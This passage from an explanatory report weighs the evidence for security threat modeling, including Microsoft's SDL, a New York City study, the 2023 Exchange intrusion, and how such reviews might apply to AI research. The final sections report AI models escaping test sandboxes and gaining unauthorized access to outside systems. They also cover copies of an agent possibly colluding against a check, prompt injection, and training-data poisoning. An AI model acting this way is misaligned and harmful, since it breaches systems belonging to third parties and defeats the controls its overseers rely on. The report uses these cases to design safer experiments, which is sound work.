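The total fell by 40 percent from 2000 to 2001, before Gates sent his memo. If the Windows count had fallen in proportion, Windows Server 2003 would have had about 37 bulletins, or about 45 using the 2002 total. It had 24, so the general decline probably doesn't explain the whole difference of 38 bulletins between the two systems, but it could account for 17 to 25 of them.

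Bulletins are also a poor unit, because one bulletin can cover several vulnerabilities. In July 2003, after the SQL Server push, Microsoft (2003) published a single bulletin for the database. It fixed three newly discovered vulnerabilities, according to a list by the software company GFI. If Microsoft put more fixes into each bulletin over the years, the bulletin count would fall even if the number of vulnerabilities stayed the same.

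Another part of the drop may come from features that Microsoft switched off or made harder to reach. The Windows comparison counts only bulletins rated Critical or Important, and the same mistake in the code can get a different rating on each system. For example, Microsoft rated a vulnerability in the service that tracks software licenses Critical on one version of Windows 2000 but Moderate on Windows Server 2003. A bulletin for that vulnerability alone would count against only the older system, although both contained the mistake. Microsoft also rated a vulnerability in the login component Critical on Windows 2000 but Low on Windows Server 2003.

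Customers benefit from safer default settings, and Lipner and Howard count them as part of the SDL. They report that the Final Security Review significantly affected which features were on by default in Windows Server 2003. The lower count is therefore some evidence that the program as a whole works, but weaker evidence that the teams' threat models found the right problems, since a company can switch off rarely used features without analyzing each one.

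Microsoft also introduced better tools and training at around the same time as threat modeling, so the bulletin counts can't show how much each one contributed.

The number of reported vulnerabilities also depends on where attackers and outside researchers choose to look. Lipner told eWeek that as Microsoft's products improved, attackers would "look elsewhere". If they did, reported vulnerabilities would fall faster than actual ones. For SQL Server and Exchange, outsiders may also have found the easiest vulnerabilities before the service pack, so the number reported afterwards could have fallen even without a security push.

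Lipner and Howard also make a less prominent observation that deals with this problem better. When outsiders reported a vulnerability in an existing version of Windows, Microsoft checked whether it also affected the version under development. For Windows XP Service Pack 2, security changes that Microsoft had planned but not yet announced eliminated a significant number of the reported vulnerabilities. Outsiders' attention can't explain this, because Microsoft checked both versions against the same vulnerabilities. However, Lipner and Howard don't say how many were eliminated, and the check can't detect vulnerabilities that exist only in the new version.

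Such comparisons need to account for when a vulnerability became known. *Microsoft Revises 2 Security Bulletins* (Bekker, 2003) describes a critical vulnerability that affected every version of Windows except Windows Server 2003. Microsoft had first published a bulletin about the problem in July 2002, when it thought the fault was in SQL Server. Windows Server 2003 was still in development then, so its developers may have fixed a bug they already knew about rather than avoided it through the new process.

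A 2006 comparison of SQL Server with Oracle's database by David Litchfield, a security researcher at NGS Software, also favors Microsoft. Microsoft's *Benefits of the Security Development Life Cycle* (2006) reports that he credited the SDL for SQL Server's very low number of vulnerabilities since 2002, because Microsoft learned from each mistake and improved its process. He thought Oracle kept making the same basic mistakes. But Litchfield was judging Oracle's process from outside, and the two databases differed in much more than how their makers reviewed them.

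Windows Server 2003 also shipped with serious vulnerabilities. In July 2003, Microsoft issued a Critical bulletin for a memory error that could let an attacker run code, and GFI lists Windows Server 2003 among the affected systems. Howard tells readers in a heading of *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Building More Secure Software* that they will never reach zero vulnerabilities.

### Two hours per person in New York

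Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2018), in *The Battle for New York*, studied the first use of threat modeling at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the networks of a city government with more than 300,000 employees. The organization had relied mainly on commercial security products and compliance standards. In 2017, 25 of its 67 staff completed the study. They averaged almost 15 years' experience in computing and security, but none had applied a threat modeling method before.

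The participants used Center of Gravity, a method from military strategy, rather than STRIDE. Each participant states the goal of their work, lists everything they use to achieve it, and picks the one asset on which the rest depends. They then ask what that asset needs in order to work, what would make it fail, and who or what could cause the failure, and use the answers to list countermeasures. Like the risk-first teams at the automotive companies, they start from what matters most.

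Participants took a one-hour class. Each then applied the method to their own job in an individual session, where a researcher asked questions but did not suggest ideas. This took them just under 37 minutes on average, and they proposed 147 measures in total. By their own assessment, 33 percent of the measures were new, 31 percent would improve existing defenses, and the city already had the remaining 36 percent in place.

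Two of the organization's leaders judged that 24 of the 25 plans would address the threats they described, but that only 16 were detailed enough to carry out immediately. One of the vaguer plans included "Better change control. Better roll back procedures." A month later, 21 participants said they had carried out at least one of their measures. Some had turned a meeting-room wall into a board of urgent priorities and were working through them in two-week periods.

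The researchers measured the effects of three of the measures over 120 days.

| Measure | Result after 120 days |
|---|---|
| 1,331 new sensors on computers that nobody had been monitoring | Staff detected and responded to 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of them critical |
| A second login step for 80 accounts | It stopped attempts to take over five accounts with special privileges |
| A 24-hour trial in which 17 outside researchers looked for vulnerabilities | They found three in a public web server, and the city fixed them |

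The five accounts are the most convincing result. The attackers reached the second login step, so they presumably had the right passwords and would have got in without it. The 541 intrusion attempts are harder to interpret. Nobody had monitored those computers before, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. The city's lead engineer for the sensors thought that every attempt could have led to a successful attack or an outage, but nobody knows how many would have. Some may have come from attackers returning to computers they had infected before the city installed the sensors.

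Stevens and colleagues had no control group, which they say the working environment didn't allow, so it is unclear how much the method contributed. Extra login steps and sensors are standard advice, and experienced staff might have proposed them if simply given two hours and asked what to fix. The participants were also volunteers, researchers were watching, and managers were ready to act on the results, any of which could have helped.

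Stevens and colleagues reply that the city already followed the applicable standards and still lacked these protections. That is good reason to think the exercise helped, whether or not the particular method did. The exercise also shows that beginners can propose measures worth adopting in about two hours each, including the class. But the participants were improving the defenses of a network already in use, where a new sensor can start catching attacks the same day. A design review tries to prevent vulnerabilities in a system that hasn't been built yet, and its benefits would take longer to appear and be harder to count.

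### Amazon's trained champions

AWS reports that security reviews for teams with a Security Guardian, a trained volunteer, produced 22.5 percent fewer medium- or high-severity findings and took about 26.9 percent less time. AWS concludes that these teams fix more problems before the review.

That may well be true, but reviewers also tend to find less when they spend less time on a product. If an ordinary review takes 100 hours and produces 100 findings, one with a Guardian would take 73.1 hours and produce 77.5 findings, or 1.06 per hour instead of 1. We would expect nearly the same rate if the products were no safer and the reviewers just stopped earlier, or if the products were safer and the reviewers stopped once they had dealt with everything. We can't tell from these two figures which happened.

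AWS doesn't say how many reviews it compared, over what period, or whether the products were similar. Guardians volunteer, so their teams may have cared more about security to begin with. An AWS reviewer decides whether each release can go ahead, so a finding during the review is usually a problem caught before launch. Fewer findings are an improvement only if fewer problems also reach customers. A better measure would be the number of vulnerabilities found after launch in products with and without a Guardian.

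### The 2023 email intrusion

In May and June 2023, hackers read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people through Microsoft's Exchange Online service. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and the hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board was a US government body, with members from industry, that investigated major cyber incidents. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) links the hackers to the Chinese government and concludes that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate".

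The hackers had stolen a signing key. When someone logs in to their email, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a piece of data that identifies the user to the mail server. The system signs the token with a secret key, and the mail server checks the signature. Anyone with the key can therefore make a token for any user the key covers. The stolen key dated from 2016 and was for consumer accounts, such as personal Outlook addresses. It should not have given access to company or government mailboxes.

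It did so because of a change Microsoft had made at its customers' request, which gave programs a single place to look up the valid keys for both consumer and business accounts. Microsoft didn't adequately update the software that programs used to check tokens, so some programs, including the mail service, couldn't distinguish the two kinds of key.

The key should also have been out of use, since Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. Microsoft replaced its consumer keys by hand, and in 2021 it stopped replacing them altogether after a major outage linked to that process. It had no alert for the age of active keys. The State Department discovered the intrusion through an alert based on logs it paid extra for. When the Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key.

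### Did review fail?

The mix-up between consumer and business keys is the sort of design flaw that a review should find. A reviewer with a diagram of the change could have asked what would stop a consumer key from opening a business account. The Board's description of the change doesn't mention a design review, so we can't tell whether reviewers missed the flaw or never saw the change. If they did see the change, missing the flaw would be unsurprising, because careful analysts overlook many threats.

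A review before release couldn't have caught the old key, however. Microsoft designed the consumer identity system more than 20 years before the Board's report, so the system is older than the SDL. Microsoft decided to stop replacing keys much later, and that decision was about how to run the system, not about a new feature. It was in effect an exception to a security rule, with no expiry date to prompt another look at the old keys. A company that reviews only new designs needs some other way to catch decisions like this.

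Microsoft also had reason to know about the general threat. In 2009, hackers whom investigators have linked to the same group broke into Google and many other companies, and the Board says that the other major cloud providers then redesigned their identity systems with such attacks in mind. Google, for example, began recording most of the tokens it issued in a database, so a forged token would fail the check even if its signature was valid. Amazon's and Oracle's systems gave each customer separate keys, which limits what one stolen key can open. The Board found that Microsoft had not given enough priority to redesigning its older systems. Another session of listing threats would not have solved this problem, because the threat was already known and Microsoft had done too little about it.

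The comparison with other providers is useful but limited, because the Board learned about their protections largely from the providers themselves and did not measure how often each company suffered an intrusion. The single intrusion it investigated can't show that the SDL doesn't work, but it does show that a company can have one of the most elaborate review processes in the industry and still leave a critical system badly protected for years.

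The Board told Microsoft to assess and address security risks fully before deploying new features, and called on all cloud providers to base their identity systems on "a rigorous threat model". It also quoted Gates's 2002 instruction to choose security over features, and concluded that Microsoft had drifted away from it. The Board thought Microsoft's chief executive and board of directors needed to oversee the repairs directly.

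### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft had announced a large repair program, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, while the Board was still investigating. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025) reports that by April 2025 the work had taken, by the company's estimate, the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months. The program had 28 objectives, including stronger protection for identities and safer default settings. Cyber Security News' *Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative* reports that five objectives were then nearing completion and Microsoft had made significant progress on 11.

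Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) states that three objectives have reached their target, three are nearing completion and twelve have made significant progress. Microsoft's *Operationalizing security* puts the total at 28 in November 2025. If the total was still 28 in July 2026, ten objectives were in none of these groups, and Microsoft had fully met about a tenth of its objectives more than two and a half years after the announcement.

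These figures measure work done, and they come from Microsoft's assessment of itself. They don't show whether break-ins or vulnerabilities have become less common, though the work may well be reducing both. Much of the program consists of protections that operate continuously without a reviewer, such as default settings and automatic enforcement of rules. Microsoft still supports the older method too, and lists a guide to threat modeling for AI systems among the program's new guidance.

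### An experiment that would settle it

The most direct test would be a randomized trial inside a large company. The company would randomly choose which of a few hundred similar projects get a threat modeling session, so that the reviewed group isn't made up of keen teams that volunteered. After the projects were finished, security testers who didn't know which projects had had a session would spend the same number of hours attacking each one, since real attackers choose where to look and may examine some projects more than others.

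A third group should get a meeting of the same length in which people discuss what could go wrong without following a method. If both kinds of meeting reduced vulnerabilities equally, the benefit would come from setting time aside to think about security. The New York study lacked this comparison. Stevens and colleagues call for comparisons between methods, ideally in working organizations.

The testers should count serious vulnerabilities rather than break-ins, which are too rare. Suppose 1 percent of projects suffer a serious break-in each year and reviews cut this to 0.5 percent. The company would need about 4,700 projects in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Suppose instead that the testers find an average of two serious vulnerabilities in an ordinary project and 1.5 in a reviewed one. If vulnerabilities occur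 independently, about 110 projects per group would be enough. Some projects have far more vulnerabilities than others, so the company would need more than that, but still far fewer than 4,700.

A trial should assign whole teams to each group rather than single projects, because a developer who learns threat modeling on one project will probably use it on the next. Managers may refuse to leave risky projects without a review, but they could introduce reviews gradually, choose at random which teams start first, and compare them with the teams still waiting. Microsoft came close to this in 2002, when its product teams held their security pushes one after another, but it didn't choose the order at random.

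AWS could run a version of the trial without dropping any of its existing reviews. It could accept a group of volunteers as Guardians, train a randomly chosen half immediately, and train the rest a year later. Both groups would then consist of volunteers, and AWS could compare how many vulnerabilities reached customers from each group's products during that year.

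## What does the practice cost, and why do teams skip it or do it badly?

Threat modeling requires mainly people's time. The most detailed figures come from Toreon, a Belgian firm that sells threat modeling and training, and cover only its own experts' hours. Yskout and colleagues, one of whom works at Toreon, report an average of 69 hours per project with a standard deviation of 32 hours, so projects of 40 or 100 hours were not unusual. They also list the time spent on each step of a 45-hour project that they examined in detail.

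| Step | Experts' hours |
|---|---|
| Kick-off meeting | 3 |
| Meeting to draw the system | 7 |
| Checking and finishing the diagram | 8 |
| Meeting to list threats | 8 |
| Analyzing and ranking the threats | 8 |
| Preparing the final meeting | 4 |
| Quality check | 4 |
| Final meeting | 3 |

Listing and analyzing threats took 16 of the 45 hours, so even finding threats instantly would save only about a third of the experts' time.

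The customer's own staff probably spend more time than the experts. The meetings took 21 expert hours, so if one expert ran them all and six of the customer's people attended, those six spent 126 hours in total. Six is a guess, because Yskout and colleagues don't give attendance figures. Inviting four people instead of six would save 42 hours, almost as much as doing without the expert altogether, but the company might leave out someone who knows where the system is weak.

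Teams also need training. The security staff whom Verreydt and colleagues interviewed in the Netherlands usually taught the method at the start of a session, in anything from two or three slides to a 45-minute talk. Some also handed out reading material, though one doubted that teams read it. Another thought that a team could do all but the last 5 percent of the work alone after seeing one session. That seems optimistic, since the trained beginners in the newspaper experiment missed almost two-thirds of the threats. At one organization, an employee learned by following a hired expert around for three months.

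### Waiting, upkeep and false alarms

A team may have to wait for someone from security. The Dutch interviewees said they had too few people to help every development team, and some teams asked for a session just before a deadline. High-risk applications that were already in use took up much of the experts' time, which left less for new designs.

None of these researchers measured the wait, but a standard queueing formula shows how fast it can grow. Suppose one reviewer needs a day per review on average, requests arrive at random, and some reviews take much longer than others. If reviews fill a share *u* of the reviewer's time, the average wait before a review starts is

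*u* / (1 − *u*) days.

Projects wait one day for a reviewer who is busy 50 percent of the time, four days for one who is busy 80 percent of the time, and 19 days for one who is busy 95 percent of the time. A manager who keeps reviewers fully booked to save money may therefore lose more from project delays.

Threat models also go out of date. Yskout and colleagues say that repeating the whole process is often the only practical way to revise one, particularly if nobody recorded the assumptions behind it. Jamil, ben Othmane and Valani (2021), in *Threat Modeling of Cyber-Physical Systems in Practice*, interviewed 11 security experts who work on systems such as vehicles, and found that organizations often didn't update a threat model after changing the system. One of the three researchers worked for Security Compass, which sells threat modeling tools, but Verreydt and colleagues also found that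 most models were one-time efforts.

False alarms take time to dismiss after the session ends. In the repeated STRIDE experiment, each pair of students worked for about two hours and reported roughly ten wrong threats. If somebody needs 15 minutes to dismiss each one, dismissing them all takes two and a half hours, longer than the analysis. Tools can make this worse. One Dutch interviewee considered having a tool open a ticket for every threat it reported, but pictured ending up with ten thousand. Interviewees also complained that Microsoft's tool needed a lot of detail, such as which version of an encryption protocol each connection uses, before it produced anything useful.

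### Do flaws really cost more to fix late?

Companies often justify these costs by arguing that a flaw is far more expensive to fix late than early. The usual evidence is a chart in Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, with data from large systems at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies. On that chart, the cost of a fix in a large project rises about a hundredfold before the software reaches customers.

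In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced nearly every citation for this claim back to Boehm's book or related work. For example, a 2004 report on NASA projects listed nine earlier sources, but only Boehm's book used real project data, and four of the others were made-up examples. Even so, software engineers in a small survey agreed more with one version of the claim than with any of ten other rules of thumb.

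Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged when each defect entered the project, when they removed it, and how long they worked. The researchers divided the time spent on each review or test by the number of defects it removed, so their figures include the time spent both finding and fixing defects. These are the median minutes per defect.

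| Where the defect began | Review at that stage | Testing single parts | Testing parts together | Testing the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

None of the increases in this table is statistically significant. The only significant increase, which is not in the table, was for defects from the planning stage. These took 8 minutes each in a requirements review and 24 minutes each when developers tested single parts, a threefold increase rather than a hundredfold one.

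The result is weaker evidence about security flaws than it seems, because the records stop when the software reaches customers. They leave out emergency updates and the work of getting customers to install them. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies found steep increases before delivery too, while their own study found none. That is a good argument against the chart, but it is little help in estimating the cost of a fix after release. The evidence on that cost is thin. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM told a workshop that in large projects a fix after delivery cost more than a hundred times as much as an early one, but they didn't provide the underlying data.

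The projects were also mostly small, with a median team of six people working for 61 days, and about a quarter of the fixes were simple changes to documentation. A typical defect took around ten minutes to fix, far less than redesigning how a company issues login tokens would take. All the teams used a method that emphasizes careful early review, and two of the four authors worked for the institute that developed it. Menzies and colleagues don't claim that their result holds for other kinds of project.

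The records also include only defects that were fixed. If a team finds a deep flaw late and decides to live with it, the flaw never appears as an expensive repair. One Dutch interviewee, for example, described finding "quite insurmountable problems" in software after a late session.

Catching ordinary defects early probably won't save enough repair time to justify a review. The largest significant difference that Menzies and colleagues found was 16 minutes per defect, while the students in the newspaper experiment needed about an hour to find and write up one correct threat. The economic case therefore depends on catching a few very expensive flaws. Suppose a review takes 40 person-hours, and a serious design flaw takes 10 hours to fix before release and 1,000 hours afterwards. The review then breaks even if it catches such a flaw in about one project out of 25. A company that reviews only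 its riskier projects is more likely to reach that rate than one that reviews everything.

### Why teams skip it

STRIDE is popular among people who already do threat modeling. Shostack + Friends' *State of Threat Modeling 2024-2025* reports that 88 percent of respondents to a community survey named it as part of their company's approach. The survey can't be used to estimate how many companies do threat modeling at all, because people who don't do it had little reason to answer.

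Kaur, Powers and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 people who work on open-source software for *Threat modeling is very formal, it's very technical, and also very hard*. Only a few followed a structured method, and just one of those used STRIDE. Nearly all the others considered threats as they came to mind. Some kept a mental list of common attacks, and some applied standard defenses without asking what the defenses were for. The researchers had sought out people who think about security, so the average open-source project probably does less.

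Many of these developers are volunteers, and they worried that a formal process would drive contributors away. One said that threat modeling "doesn't sound that much fun" compared with building things. People in very small teams saw little point in it. Others thought a structured method would add work but wouldn't help unless the project also had a security expert, because a category such as "tampering" doesn't explain how an attack works.

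Some of this reluctance comes from overestimating the work involved. Several developers assumed that a structured method requires thorough documentation and a review of the whole system. But one who drew attack trees skipped the documentation, and Shostack has long argued for using STRIDE as a quick prompt.

About half of the developers thought their informal habits were good enough, and Kaur and colleagues couldn't show that the developers were wrong. The researchers counted known vulnerabilities in 32 of the projects. The three with more structured methods had 0, 2 and 95. Most of the rest had none or one, though some had more than 30. The projects differ too much in size and purpose for these counts to show which approach works better.

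Paid developers also run short of time. In *Challenges in Developing Secure Software*, Mattukat, Langstrof and Lichter (2025) interviewed 19 managers, architects and developers at 12 German companies about secure development in general. Interviewees mentioned the complexity of security most often (12 mentions), followed by constant change (eight) and high costs (seven). Only three explicitly mentioned a shortage of experts, though others hinted at it. One manager said that customers never claim not to need security, but often put new features first when they have to choose. This means a company can neglect security for years without anyone deciding to.

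Short development cycles add to the pressure. Cruzes, Jaatun and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges and Experiences with Applying Microsoft Threat Modeling in Agile Development Projects*, followed five projects at one company and recorded 21 difficulties with STRIDE. Verreydt and colleagues say that these resemble what they heard in the Netherlands, where one interviewee called STRIDE "cumbersome" in a sprint. Another complained that the time it takes grows exponentially with the number of data flows. The growth is actually linear, since each flow adds three cells to the standard table, but 40 flows still add 120 cells, which is a lot for a team to review in two weeks.

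*Adopting threat modelling in agile software development projects* (Bernsmed, Cruzes and colleagues, 2021) draws on the observations of those five teams, interviews with eight people at four organizations, a survey of 45 students, and interviews with seven teams at one organization. Verreydt and colleagues note that this work, like theirs, found that developers did most of the threat modeling and needed a better way to fit it into their usual routine.

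### How a session goes wrong

Timing is difficult even for a willing team. If the team starts too early, nobody knows what the system will include. If it starts too late, there is too much to cover in one session, and some design decisions are hard to reverse.

Next, the team needs an accurate diagram. The Dutch interviewees said that existing documentation was almost never up to date, so people spent the first part of a session working out what the system looked like. One interviewee called this a bit of a waste of time. That seems a little harsh, since finding out that the team can't agree on how its system works is useful. Others valued threat modeling because it makes people update their documentation.

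People stop paying attention in long sessions, especially when one or two participants dominate or the discussion becomes too technical. Some groups argue about the method before they look at the system. Interviewees with a background in penetration testing sometimes treated the session as preparation for a test and got stuck on details. Incident responders, who know which attacks actually happen, rarely had time to attend.

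Threat modeling fails most seriously when nobody acts on the results. At most of the Dutch organizations, the development team was responsible for following up, and the security team stepped in only for severe problems. Follow-up depended largely on the product owner, who decides what the team works on next. Some fixes needed help from another team or an outside hosting company, which could take a long exchange of tickets, emails and phone calls. Teams also sometimes assumed that another team would deal with a threat.

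*Threat modeling in Dutch organizations* (Sion, Verreydt and Yskout, 2023), the longer report on the same interviews, concludes that raising developers' awareness of security may be an even more important benefit than finding threats. If so, a session can be worth holding even when nobody reads the write-up. But awareness helps mainly with the next design, and it doesn't protect users of the current system if the team finds a serious threat and doesn't address it.

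Managers could insist on follow-up, but many didn't see the benefit of threat modeling or couldn't interpret the reports. The security staff had little evidence to offer them. "It's an article of faith," one said, "and we are part of the threat modeling church." One suggestion was to compare each threat model with the results of a later penetration test to see which problems the team had missed. This would at least give managers some numbers, although penetration testers also miss problems.

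### What the law now requires

Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, companies will no longer be able to skip security risk assessment for most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting since September 11, 2026. Most of the other duties begin on December 11, 2027, when manufacturers must assess a product's security risks, take them into account in the design, and keep the written assessment up to date while they support the product. The act doesn't prescribe STRIDE or any other method. It exempts open-source software developed without any commercial purpose, so it will put little direct pressure on hobby projects.

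In the US, a law in force since March 29, 2023 requires makers of connected medical devices to include security information in their applications to sell them. Since October 1, 2023, the Food and Drug Administration has been prepared to refuse applications that lack this information. The agency's guidance asks applicants to include a threat model.

A weak analysis is more likely to go unnoticed under the EU act than under the American system. An American regulator examines a device maker's documents before the device goes on sale. The EU act lets manufacturers of most ordinary products declare their own compliance, so an outsider may never see the risk assessment unless an authority asks for it.

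### How the practice lasts, and how it turns into paperwork

Most of the Dutch interviewees thought teams keep threat modeling going only if they find it useful themselves. They wanted managers to give teams time for it rather than order them to do it. But most interviewees were advocates of the practice, and Verreydt and colleagues found no organization that had tried it and given up, so we can't tell whether organizations give up because their teams aren't motivated or because they have too little money or too few experts.

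Their more practical advice was to make threat modeling part of a team's normal work, since the team knows best when its design is about to change. Teams that started earlier and repeated the exercise found the sessions simpler and shorter. Visible successes also help, and security teams share them with managers. At one organization, threat modeling done while buying a system later prevented a ransomware attack. Penetration testers could also tell a team when its defenses have held up, instead of handing over a nearly empty report that looks like wasted money.

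A company can also spare most developers the full analysis. In one large open-source project that Kaur and colleagues describe, a company's security team built a structured threat model with outside auditors and turned it into a checklist. Every developer uses the checklist when reviewing code, and the security team often updates it after someone reports a vulnerability. New developers can follow it without reading the threat model. The checklist won't help with kinds of threats the security team never considered, so somebody still has to repeat the full analysis from time to time.

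Requiring threat modeling can make people less open. One Dutch interviewee expected that once it became a compliance requirement, people would "just not write stuff down anymore". They would have a reason not to, since a written threat creates work and proves that the team knew about it. Verreydt and colleagues therefore advise organizations to encourage any kind of thinking about security instead of imposing a strict method. If a company still requires threat modeling for high-risk applications, it could reduce the incentive to hide threats by making it easy to record one and accept it openly.

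An inherited threat model or a completed framework can also give people false confidence. A few of the open-source developers had copied another project's code and inherited its threat model. One reviewed the model and added threats that seemed relevant, while another assumed that the original analysis still covered the copy. A third developer had seen people "fool themselves into thinking they're secure" because they had ticked every box in a framework.

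A manager can check for this by asking what the last few threat models changed. A single model that led to no changes may mean the design was good, but if 20 in a row led to none, the teams are probably just filling in a form.

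## Which parts carry over to risky AI research, and which do not?

The routine of a security review carries over well to AI research. A team can diagram the planned experiment, ask what could go wrong with each part, name an owner and record a decision. The review has to happen earlier, because an experiment can do harm long before anyone releases a product. Assumptions about who causes the harm also have to change, since the harm may come from the model or from no one in particular.

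### What AI developers check now

The leading AI developers publish safety frameworks, which mostly apply checks to models. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) publishes Risk Reports that quantify the risk from all its deployed models. The policy also sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model poses a new kind of risk. One threshold, as Anthropic clarified it in April 2026, is the ability to double the pace of progress in AI capabilities compared with 2018 to 2024.

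Some checks happen before release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers a review before internal deployment, when its staff start using a model in their work. It also covers monitoring and sandboxing (running a model in a closed environment) during training and testing. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, notes in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that Google DeepMind has added internal deployment to its framework. The institute urges OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before broad use begins rather than afterwards. A company could also review individual experiments under unpublished internal rules, so readers can't tell from the public frameworks whether any company does.

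In these documents, a "threat model" usually means an account of how AI could cause a catastrophe, such as a model pursuing its own goals in a high-stakes setting. A research team can agree with that account without examining how its own experiment might go wrong.

Outside reviewers have had limited access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the August report's section on misaligned models. Its reviewers worked from the report alone, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it made no redactions. Reviewers who see only a document can find gaps in its argument but not a misconfigured sandbox. That October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to the company's *An update on independent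 evaluators* (2026).

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that after training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve the capabilities of later ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company calls the wait an experiment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait for every new model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Staff can use the time to examine a model, but the wait doesn't replace an examination, and it starts only after the training run has finished.

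Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also wants a law requiring risk assessments. In a passage that Lifland quotes, companies would have to complete one each time they start training a new frontier model or deploying it internally. Like a hazard review, the assessment would come before the work. But it would apply to whole models, and a laboratory runs many smaller experiments between frontier models.

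### The diagram, the prompts, the owner and the record

A data flow diagram suits a training run well. The examples the model learns from are a data store, the program that scores its answers is a process, and any website it can reach is an outside party. The training data needs closer review than an ordinary data store because it shapes what the model will later do. In Microsoft's example, an attacker poisons the training data of a face-recognition login system so that it accepts a picture of a raccoon with a monocle, and anyone with the picture can then get in.

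Reviewing the diagram part by part also works for research, although the prompts need additions. For example, STRIDE's question about tampering applies directly to the program that scores the model's answers. The team should ask whether a person or the model itself could alter the scores.

An experiment needs a named owner at least as much as one of Mozilla's services does. A training run may continue overnight, so its owner must be reachable and have the authority to stop it. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes a failure scenario in which security staff detect that an AI agent is trying to send out confidential code, but lack the authority to shut it down while research managers want the work finished.

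A recorded decision is useful mainly because it includes the assumptions behind it. In 2026, Anthropic found four cybersecurity tests in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real computer systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left all four test environments, which one outside partner had built, connected to the open internet (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

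A diagram alone probably wouldn't have prevented this, because it would have shown the closed environment everyone intended. The mistake was made in building the environment, so it resembles a bug more than a design flaw. But if the team had written down "no internet access" as an assumption, someone could have tried to load a web page from inside the environment before the test began. The record is therefore most useful when each important assumption comes with a test and the name of whoever ran it.

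### Harm before any release

Microsoft could hold its final review shortly before release because the product couldn't harm customers until they received it. In AI research, a test can harm outsiders while it is running. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. They then reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published nine days later, reports that the disclosure led the company to search its own records.

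Companies use such tests to learn what a model can do and to inform decisions about release, so the work that supports a release gate can be dangerous too. The models in Anthropic's tests were also running without their usual protections against misuse in cyberattacks. This is standard practice, because testers learn little about a model's ability to attack if it refuses to try. A gate that protects outsiders therefore has to come before the test starts.

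A company can delay training as well as release. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The Straits Times reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It also reports that the extra time helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in internal systems, though that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were.

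Even a good review before a run starts isn't enough, because people also need to notice when the run goes wrong. The earliest known incident at Anthropic took place in January 2026, but the company didn't identify it until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) but missed the relevant ones.

### When the model is an insider

Security reviewers usually spend most of their time on the places where outsiders can send input into a system. An AI model in a research run is already inside the system, and it may have passwords, tools and permission to change code because it needs them for its work. In that respect it resembles Kohnfelder and Garg's rogue administrator.

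A model can behave like a bad insider without having a grudge or a plan. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' "motivated reasoning" and willingness to do harmful things to complete a narrow task. It also covers a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorized actions. This behavior can therefore cause trouble even when the network is set up as intended.

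A team can adapt its diagram by drawing a trust boundary around the model. For each arrow that leaves the model, the team asks what would happen if the model sent the most harmful output it could. Safeguards that use AI need the same caution. Mylius analyzes a system in which one check is a second copy of the agent, and points out that the two copies might collude, so a reviewer shouldn't count the second copy as an independent safeguard.

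Other trust boundaries become harder to draw. Google's safe database modules keep commands separate from visitors' input. A language model receives both as text, so it can follow an instruction in a web page it was reading for information. This is called prompt injection. In its February 2026 account of the SDL for AI, Microsoft argues that AI systems "collapse" the clear trust boundaries of conventional software, because prompts, retrieved documents, stored memory and outside tools all feed into the same system.

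The boundary is still worth drawing if the team treats a model's output as no more trustworthy than the least trustworthy thing the model has read. This rule is demanding because once an agent has browsed the web, a person or a tool has to check all the code it writes afterwards. Microsoft's planned guidance addresses some of the same issues, including agents' identities and permissions, protection of their memory, and ways to shut them down safely. The announcement reports no results on whether teams that follow the guidance build safer systems.

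### Do AI-specific methods fill the gap?

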